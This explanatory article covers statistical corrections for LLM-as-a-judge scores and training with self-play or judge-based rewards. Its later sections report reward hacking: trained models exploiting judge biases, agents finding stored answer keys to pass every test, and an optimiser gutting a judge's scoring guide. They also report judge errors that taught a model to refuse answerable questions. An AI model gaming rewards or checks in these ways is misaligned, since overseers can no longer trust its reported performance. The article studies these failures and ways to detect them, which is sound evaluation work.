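This happened with real models in a study by Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 717 multiple-choice biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. These are Gemma's leads over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

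| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

Most of the problems came from sensitivity, the share of correct answers that a judge accepts. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of these rejections may have been fair. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key recorded only the final letter, which a model can get right with bad reasoning.

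The error that a borrowed correction adds to a model's score is

[θ × (its q₁ − the borrowed q₁) − (1 − θ) × (its q₀ − the borrowed q₀)] / J,

where J comes from the borrowed rates. For model B in the invented example, this is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 13 points. The same mismatch would cost twice as much with a judge whose J was 0.3.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. In biology, with Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against using a shared correction. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were really 0.3 points apart. Passing the check therefore doesn't make a shared correction safe, especially when the models are close.

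A judge can also get the gap between two models right when both scores are wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large gave Gemma a raw score of 72% and Qwen 70%, more than double their true accuracies of 33% and 31%. Because the two errors were about the same size, they cancelled out and the gap was almost exactly right.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), corrects the judge's average without using sensitivity and specificity. It measures the difference between the judge's average and people's on a labelled sample, then subtracts it from the judge's average on the unlabelled answers. Suppose people accept 71% of 200 labelled answers and the judge accepts 74%, which is 3 points too high. If the judge accepts 72% of another 1,000 answers, PPI estimates that 69% of them are correct.

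A refinement called PPI++ lets researchers decide how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = people's average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled ones).

With λ = 1, this is ordinary PPI, which gives 71 + (72 − 74) = 69%. With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the judge and is 71%. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track people's labels. For the judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, it is about 0.5, which gives 70%.

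The choice of method makes a large difference to precision. If the true accuracy is 70%, and researchers have 200 randomly chosen human labels and 1,000 further verdicts from this judge, the standard formulas give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ± 9.4 points |
| Human labels alone | ± 6.4 points |
| PPI | ± 6.2 points |
| PPI++ | ± 5.3 points |

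The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that if a judge can mark unlimited test answers and its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction ever to beat human labels alone. Even at 90%, it does so only when the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where judging was easier, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

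Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as PPI. They tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals for a win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

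PPI++ was clearly the better correction, but the judges probably added nothing. The labelled samples had only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide. J was between 0.14 and 0.46 in these tests, so the judges were often little better than chance at picking the answer people preferred.

Unlike the older Rogan–Gladen correction, PPI needs the labelled answers to have the same share of correct ones as the population being scored. Suppose researchers calibrate this judge on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. It accepts 90 of the correct ones and 30 of the incorrect ones. That is 60% of a set that is 50% correct, so the judge's score appears to be 10 points too high. PPI would then subtract 10 points from a raw score of 72% and give 62%, although the truth is 70%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 70%, because the judge's sensitivity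 and specificity don't depend on how many answers of each kind are in the set.

The older correction is therefore useful when researchers want to reuse a calibration set on test answers with a different share of correct ones, but it still requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on both. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 288 audited replies to correct the difference between two experimental conditions and got an interval from −15 to +20 points, which left even the direction of the difference uncertain. More audited replies would have narrowed the interval, but they could not have shown that the judge made errors at the same rates on the 300 items under study.

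To compare two models, PPI++ needs labelled answers from each, so it avoids the error that comes from applying a shared correction to both. In Fiedler's biology test, it ranked Gemma ahead with both judges, using the same total number of labels as the shared correction. But it estimated a lead of 14 to 15 points instead of 4.8, probably because the labelled questions suited Gemma better than the test questions did. With a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so an unrepresentative set of labelled questions can skew its estimate.

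Most versions of PPI also assume that earlier results don't influence which comparisons researchers choose next. A tournament that pairs models with similar ratings breaks this assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings from such tournaments.

### How good the judge has to be

Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels a sample is worth once PPI++ has added the judge's verdicts:

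effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)).

Here m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of answers and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. For the example judge, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 human labels among 1,200 answers are equivalent to about 291 labels. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 not worth the trouble. Each model or condition should have at least 30 human labels.

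Researchers often report that a judge agrees closely with people and then run their statistics on its raw scores. Arawjo's simulations show why this is unsafe. A test that should find a false difference 5% of the time found one about 37% of the time with a judge whose kappa was 0.81. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge that closely follows people's ratings adds little random noise, so even a slight preference for one model produces a statistically significant difference.

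When human labels are very scarce, it may be worth accepting a small bias to get a steadier estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a plausible range based on the labelled sample. This lowered the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence raised the reduction to about 30% in the best cases. But if the range is wrong, the bias remains no matter how many answers the judge marks.

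### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Better statistical methods can't make up for a judge that is no more accurate than the model it is judging. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can then reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The theorem applies when the labels and verdicts each have two values, such as correct and incorrect, and researchers choose the labelled answers at random. The method may use only the verdicts and labels, not the content of the questions. The judge must agree with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is correct. Under these conditions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Even with unlimited verdicts, n labels are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) labels, which is therefore no more than 2n.

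An example shows why agreement isn't enough. A model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and three judges each give 90 correct verdicts:

| The judge's ten mistakes | ρ² | What 100 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all ten wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accepts five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| Rejects ten correct answers | 0.44 | 180 |

The top judge accepts everything, so its verdicts don't show how often the model is wrong. The bottom judge catches every wrong answer, but half of its 20 rejections are false alarms, and only human labels can show how many. As the model improves and makes fewer real errors, false alarms tend to make up a larger share of a judge's rejections.

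Dorner and colleagues also calculated how many labels a judge could save on real benchmarks. When GPT-4 judged the six models on MT-Bench, the labels were never worth quite twice their number. On MMLU, they were worth more than double only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and the gain was often far smaller. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the labels were still worth less than double when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

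Without correction, a judge that agrees with the true labels 85% of the time can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction, so it is certain to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart. To be certain of ranking models 2 points apart correctly, a judge would have to agree with the true labels more than 99% of the time for both models.

The limit matters most for the strongest models, since a newly released one may be better than every available judge. If such a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a judge must grade more than 95% of its answers correctly to have any chance of cutting the number of human labels needed by more than half. A laboratory that needs 1,000 human labels to measure the model precisely enough should expect to need at least 500 with a judge weaker than the model.

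A judge can exceed the limit when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that can run a program or read a reference solution may make far fewer mistakes than the model that wrote the answer. If it makes half as many mistakes, the labels could be as useful as up to four times as many labels without a judge. Developers can also train a specialised judge for a task with plenty of labelled examples. Many companies use cheaper models that the best judges can easily outperform, so judges can still save them a lot of labelling.

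### When people disagree about the labels

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption: people either agree or have a fixed rule for settling disagreements. If people make mistakes, the correction reproduces them. Suppose a model is correct 90% of the time, and labellers misjudge 10% of its correct answers and 10% of its incorrect ones. They would accept 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of its answers, and correcting a judge's score against their labels would also give 82%.

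The rule for settling disagreements between the people who check answers can matter more than the judge. Suppose two people check 100 answers. Both find a fault in 10, only one finds a fault in another 20, and neither finds one in the remaining 70. The judge accepts none of the first group, 8 of the second and 67 of the third, which gives a raw score of 75%.

| An answer is faulty if | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected score |
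|---|---|---|---|
| Both people find a fault | 75/90 = 83% | 10/10 = 100% | 90% |
| Either person finds a fault | 67/70 = 96% | 22/30 = 73% | 70% |

The judge's verdicts are the same in both rows, yet the model's score differs by 20 points. A narrow interval around either score would not show this difference, because it accounts only for sampling error. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results and report the scores under both rules.

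*Tiny Moves* (2026) used the stricter definition of an error, counting one only when two people who could not see each other's labels both reported it. That suits a study where the main concern is avoiding false accusations. For a safety test, where missing a real fault is worse, it may be more sensible to count any answer that one competent person flags.

Combining several people's labels into one can also make a judge look better than it is, because it hides how much the people disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this often made judges appear to match or outperform people at rating summaries of computer code and descriptions of code changes. It therefore grouped the items by how much people agreed and compared judges with people within each group. A judge that does well only where everyone agrees can still be used for the easy items, with people rating the rest.

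It also helps to report a judge's agreement with people separately from its agreement with other models, which is weaker evidence because the models may share the judge's errors. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compared its judges with four people and two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported the results for each group and for all six together. It checked the final labels that produced its results rather than the separate decisions behind them, because small errors in those decisions can add up.

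More labels help when disagreements come from carelessness, but not when a question has more than one reasonable answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) separates these two causes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples from ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and physical danger, where the right rating depends on how a person reads the instructions. Clearer instructions can resolve some of these cases. For the others, researchers can ask people to mark every rating they would accept and count the judge as wrong only when its rating falls outside that set. They can also report the share of people who would accept an answer, so that an answer accepted by half of them scores 50% instead of passing or failing by a single vote.

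## Training a model on games with itself or on a model's verdicts

A calibration set measures a judge's errors on existing answers. When developers use the same judge's verdicts as a training reward, the model's answers shift towards whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it overrates. Some developers avoid judges by training on games, where a program can determine who won. That reward is reliable, but it only rewards winning the game, and the skill may not carry over to something useful.

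### One round of self-play

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained small models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards. Each training step works like this:

1. The program picks a game, and one model plays both sides. The prompt tells it which player it is.
2. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move, and the program updates the game.
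3. At the end, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. A draw gives both 0.
4. The program subtracts the average reward that this role has recently earned in this game.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the text behind better-than-average results becomes more likely and the text behind worse-than-average results less likely.
6. The updated model plays both sides of the next games, so its opponent has improved as much as it has.

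Step 4 matters because the two roles are rarely equal. For each game and role, the program keeps a running average b, which it updates after every result R:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, adjusted reward = R − b.

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. When the researchers left this adjustment out, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

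With the adjustment, the models improved on tests that had nothing to do with the games. These are average scores on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science. The middle column shows models that imitated 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B instead of playing themselves:

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
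| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two gained 2.0 and 1.4. The base models' large gains probably came partly from skills that ordinary training also teaches, such as following rules and reasoning before answering. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. After training on all three games, it won 59.5% across six games, barely more than an ordinary instruction-trained model, which won 57.6%.

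Training on just Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, which was nearly the whole gain. The researchers suggest that games teach habits of reasoning that also help with mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for such habits in the model's output from late in training, and it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions. The overlap in case-by-case analysis fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the model learned the habit from the games.

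### Why a fixed opponent stops helping

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Against an opponent that moved at random, training collapsed. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but its reasoning scores levelled off. The researchers conclude that the model had found ways to exploit this particular opponent. The levelling off is better evidence for this than the win rate, which would also have risen if the model had been improving more generally.

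A model's win rate against its own copy stays near 50% even as it improves, so the researchers had it play the version from 16 steps earlier. It won between 50.9% and 52.3% of the time. A lead that small could be chance, but if it is real and preferences between versions are transitive, a 51.7% win rate repeated over 24 intervals would give the final model odds of about five to one of beating the first.

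Win rates against other models again depended on the opponent. The model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 1.1% against the models trained on tic-tac-toe and poker.

### Self-play when both sides can gain

In some zero-sum games, mathematicians have proved that self-play leads to the best possible strategy. No such guarantee covers games in which the players also need to cooperate, since two copies can develop habits that only they share. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested whether it works anyway. Two copies of GPT-3.5 divided a handful of books, hats and balls, to which each attached its own private values. If their final claims didn't fit together, both got nothing. Each player's reward was

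own points + λ × the other player's points,

so λ = 1 makes the game cooperative, λ = −1 makes it zero-sum, and λ = 0 leaves each player interested only in its own points.

The training method was simpler than SPIRAL's. The copies played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues in which a player had scored above average. They repeated this up to ten times, then paid 60 people to play against the trained models.

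| Game | With a copy, before and after | With a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

Without this training, GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 when playing with a copy of itself. GPT-3.5 therefore overtook a much stronger model, but mostly by learning to finish the game. With λ = 0, GPT-3.5 reached a deal with its copy in 6.8% of games before training and 96.4% afterwards. Dividing its scores by these rates gives about 6 points per deal both before and after training. In the cooperative game, however, points per deal rose from about 10 to 13. The researchers saw no sign that the model had learned negotiating tactics, and its dialogues became less varied.

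Fine-tuning on a small number of human examples helped nearly as much. After training on 300 games between people, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 against people in the λ = 0 game. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, but a third lowered it again.

In the zero-sum version, the trained copies learned to agree with each other, but they often failed to reach a deal with people and didn't improve against GPT-4. In a zero-sum negotiation, one side of any uneven deal would do better to refuse, so the players have little reason to agree. Self-play scores couldn't show this failure, so the researchers had to test the copies against other opponents.

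### Writing new games

Researchers have started to have models write the games, which people otherwise have to write by hand. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *GAMESMITH* (2026), one language model writes a game's rules, and another fills in the parts of a template that define which moves are legal, what each move does and who has won. The template's fixed code hands out the rewards and hides private information. A model from a different family then programs the same rules without seeing the first version. The researchers replay both versions from the same random starting points and reject the game if any result differs. This catches most mistakes, but a game would still pass if both models misread a rule in the same way.

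The method produced 26 new games, which the researchers expanded into hundreds of variants with different rules, board sizes or notation. They trained models in two stages, first by imitating Qwen3-32B's games against itself and then by self-play. These are averages over 13 tests:

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
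| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation added 17 points and self-play added 2.4. The new games worked somewhat better than SPIRAL's three, which brought the same model to 60.6 after imitation and 62.5 after self-play. Imitating Qwen3-32B's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems brought it to 60.8. Mistral-Nemo did better with those ordinary problems than with any games, scoring 53.7.

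With so many variants, the model plays each one only a few times, so a running average for each is unreliable. Li and colleagues combine the average ȳ of the K other results for the same game and role in the current batch with a prediction m, based on how similar games have gone:

b = (K × ȳ + κ × m) / (K + κ).

They set κ to 4, so the average of four other results counts as much as the prediction. If that average is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, b is 0.3. With SPIRAL's running average in place of b, self-play on the new games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score only from 62.5 to 62.7.

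Several of SPIRAL's researchers went further in Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *SPADE*, where one model both writes small interactive programs and learns to solve them. As the writer, it also supplies a hint for each task, and part of its reward is

success with the hint − success without it.

A task earns nothing if it is so easy that the solver succeeds without a hint, or so hard that it fails even with one. In one generated task, the hint raised average success from 0.30 to 0.65, for a reward of 0.35. A larger part of the reward goes to tasks that the solver wins about half the time. Training on these tasks raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on eight tests from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 for the best fixed set of tasks.

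### A verdict as the reward

When no rule can score an answer, one step of training with a judge looks like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's average. Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 become +2, 0, 0 and −2.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the answers above average more likely and those below average less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
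5. The updated model answers the next prompts.

If the judge only picks the better of two answers, developers can use direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]).

Here w is the preferred answer and l is the other one. p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that it gave that answer before training. β sets how strongly the verdict counts, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other.

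In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the verdicts used for training. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Constitutional AI* introduced an influential version. A model used a written list of principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, and its choices replaced people's votes. People still voted on helpfulness, but they influenced harmlessness by writing the principles instead of casting thousands of individual votes.

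"Self-Rewarding Language Models" (2024) describes a model that writes answers and judges them itself. Training on those judgments can improve both its judging and its writing, but any quality it wrongly rewards will become more common in its answers.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used one model that both writes the prompts, as the "Challenger", and answers each of them several times, as the "Solver". The Solver's reward comes from a separate reward model that scores the answers, and the Challenger's reward rises as the Solver's falls. If the Solver averages 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on another, the overall average is 0.6. Subtracting the Solver's average on each prompt from 0.6 gives the Challenger adjusted rewards of −0.3 and +0.3.

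In some runs, this contest degenerated. With one reward model, the Solver began answering most requests in Python code, even when no one had asked for it. The researchers then had the original model grade each exchange on seven points, such as whether the request was clear and the answer useful, and added that grade to both rewards. After this change, neither role could raise its reward by producing nonsense, and training stayed stable.

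With GPT-4o as judge, the trained Llama 3.2 3B won 40.6% of comparisons with the untrained version on AlpacaEval. A model trained on prompts from an existing dataset won 40.9%. Ties don't count as wins in these rates, and the researchers put the untrained model's win rate against itself at one third, so 40.6% is an improvement only if many of the other comparisons were ties. The method needs no prompts from people, but it relies on a reward model trained on preferences, so it is less free of data than the paper's title suggests.

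Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses no judge. It starts with prompts that people have already answered, and the model writes its own answer to each. The next version of the model learns to give the human answer a higher probability, relative to the model's answer, than the last version did. Once the model's answers resemble the human ones, it has nothing more to learn, so the human examples limit how much it can improve.

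### Training smaller judges on GPT-4's verdicts

A model can also learn to judge from GPT-4's verdicts. In *JudgeLM* (2023), Zhu, Wang and Wang had GPT-4 score pairs of answers to 105,000 questions and explain its scores. They fine-tuned versions of Vicuna on 100,000 of these examples, which cost about $4,000 to produce, and kept the rest for testing. The smallest judge could assess 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics processors.

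The largest judge, with 33 billion weights, agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of test pairs. Zhu and colleagues compared their best result, just over 90%, with the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench. The comparison is misleading, because copying GPT-4's verdicts is a different task from predicting what other people will prefer. On another benchmark, PandaLM, the largest judge matched human labels 75% of the time.

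GPT-4 itself matched those labels only 66% of the time, so JudgeLM seems to have done better than the model it learned from. GPT-4's score comes from an earlier study that may have prompted it differently, but a real improvement is also plausible. GPT-4 changed its verdict on about 14% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The researchers trained JudgeLM on pairs in both orders with the same verdict, and it changed its verdict on only 9%. Training can average out errors that point in different directions. But if GPT-4 consistently overrates a certain kind of answer, JudgeLM learns to do the same from its 100,000 training examples.

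### Where new information comes from

A model can't learn new facts by teaching itself, but training can make it use what it knows more reliably. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how much more a model gains from a well-informed grader. In 814 runs, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was the better choice only when the answer had a more than even chance of being accepted.

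They compared the trained models with a rule that requires no training, which samples 32 answers to each question from the original model and abstains on the questions where the answers disagree most. On new questions, models trained with the full answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this rule on a scale from 0 to 100. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge scored 0.3 points higher than the rule, which could easily be chance. The graders' extra knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred. Training had mainly taught the model to do in one attempt what it could already do with 32 attempts and a vote.

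The researchers then removed the grader and rewarded each model for giving the answer that appeared in most of the samples it produced before this training. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the results were on average within 0.2 points of those from using the answer key.

Labels from a different model can add more. Goel and colleagues trained student models with 7 to 9 billion weights on labels from smaller supervisor models that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' 79.2%. The labels helped the students use abilities they already had, and the supervisors also had some knowledge that the students lacked.

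Student models gained most when they and their supervisors made different mistakes. The correlation between gain and similarity, as measured by CAPA, was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor, so much of the pattern came from some supervisors being more accurate.

To look for knowledge that students had gained from the supervisor, they also trained each student on the true labels and picked out the test items that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right. Students trained by the supervisor got 42% of those items right. Some of that could be luck, since two students trained separately will always differ on some items.

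These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Yue and Vance. A label can give a student model an answer it would never have produced, whereas a reward can only favour answers it already gives. Self-play has the same limit, but the rules of a game create new situations and provide feedback on which attempts worked. SPADE also supplied new material by showing the model mathematics, science and programming documents before it wrote each task. Without those documents, the tasks became almost identical, and a measure of their diversity fell from 0.68 to 0.04.

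### How optimisation spoils a score

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random noise.

Over many answers the noise largely cancels out, but training can raise the score by increasing either of the other two parts. Suppose that quality and bias vary independently from answer to answer, each following a bell curve. When training favours higher-scoring answers, the share of the gain that is real is then

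variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of bias).

If quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and bias has one of 1 point, 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the gain is real. Later in training, when most poor answers have disappeared, the standard deviation of quality might be only 0.5 points. If bias still varies as much as before, only 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 20% of further gain is real. A judge can therefore be useful at the start of training and harmful by the end, even if it never changes. Quality can also fall if the features that the judge overrates make answers worse.

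A model's scores can also become unreliable without any training. In Pan, He and colleagues' *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one copy of a model edited college application essays while another copy scored them and suggested improvements. The first copy revised 23 essays by real applicants five times each. Three people then scored every version with the same instructions, without knowing its history.

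With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above people's and stayed high, while people thought the last revision was worse than the one before. The judge's scores matched people's only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but people's scores rose as well.

The cause seems to have been the shared conversation. When the same GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also too small to be statistically reliable when the writer and judge saw different numbers of previous drafts, even though one of them saw more drafts than in the shortest shared version. Giving the judge a fresh context for each draft is therefore an easy precaution.

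Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the same problem through full training runs. A judge checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, and the model's reward depended on how many its answers met. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

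| Training judge | Subject | Wrongly accepted at first | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% | No upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% | No upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o mini had agreed with the three stronger judges on 83% of the medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B had agreed on 92%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, even though its training reward was still rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge kept improving to the end.

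Many of the wrongly accepted answers met only half of a two-part criterion. In others, the judge gave credit for a point the answer only implied, or for a point on roughly the right topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both.

A better judge couldn't make up for a poor list of criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that when strong judges assessed the answers without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, because the criteria mostly rewarded answers for mentioning things.

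Some judging errors spread from a few training examples to a whole category of questions. Yue and Vance's judges tended to score correct answers about the capitals of former states too low. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right for the Roman Republic but rejected it, because the researchers had set it to accept only answers above 98%, to teach caution. Llama could name 12 such capitals among the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of them. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals in new questions that it could name before, but it still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right.

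To confirm the cause, they copied a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only those 12 verdicts by hand. Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about former capitals when all 12 were marked right, and 90% when all 12 were marked wrong.

A judge's scores can become meaningless when someone sets out to fool it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues gave the same irrelevant reply to every question and reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the correction for length.

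### Rewards and checks that are harder to fool

The safest reward is one that a program can verify, such as the result of a game, an answer key or a set of software tests. But the program also needs safeguards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the surrounding software silently entered 3 out of 5 for everything. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the change.

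In other cases, agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, though their true success rate was 68%. Wahi now runs agents where they can't reach the answers and plants a few test cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Fixed checks can also overrule the judge's approval of a change, but the judge can't overrule them. These lessons come from one company's systems, not a controlled comparison.

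When only a judge can supply the reward, a different judge should evaluate the trained model. The training judge's score almost always rises, so it is weak evidence that the model has improved. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) rescored its trained model's answers with two judges from other model families, neither of which had supplied the reward. This exposes tricks that work on only one judge.

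Checking answers with a separate judge doesn't expose tricks that work on all the judges. *Checking the Checkers* reviews experiments in which training against a judge that reasoned first produced answers that also fooled the separate judge meant to check them. Adding judges to the reward has the same limit. When Yue and Vance trained with a majority vote of five judges, their two models still refused questions on 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew, because the judges had the same doubt.

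Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They put the list of criteria into the trained model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the list. As training succeeds, the model should behave more similarly with and without the list. This measure followed the strong judges' scores closely in every run (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training.

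People still need to check some of the answers throughout training, because a judge's sensitivity and specificity on the original model's answers don't apply to a model that has been trained for hundreds of steps to produce answers the judge accepts. In the cooperative game that Liao and colleagues studied, scores with human partners began to fall before the tenth round of self-play, so a developer who tested with people only at the end would have missed the best version.

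Reviewers should also look at results by subject. Yue and Vance compared the models that had stopped answering almost all questions about former capitals with others that abstained equally often because of random rejections. Per 100 new questions, the first group refused 25.5 that they could have answered and the second refused 26.6, so the overall figures could not be used to detect the missing category.
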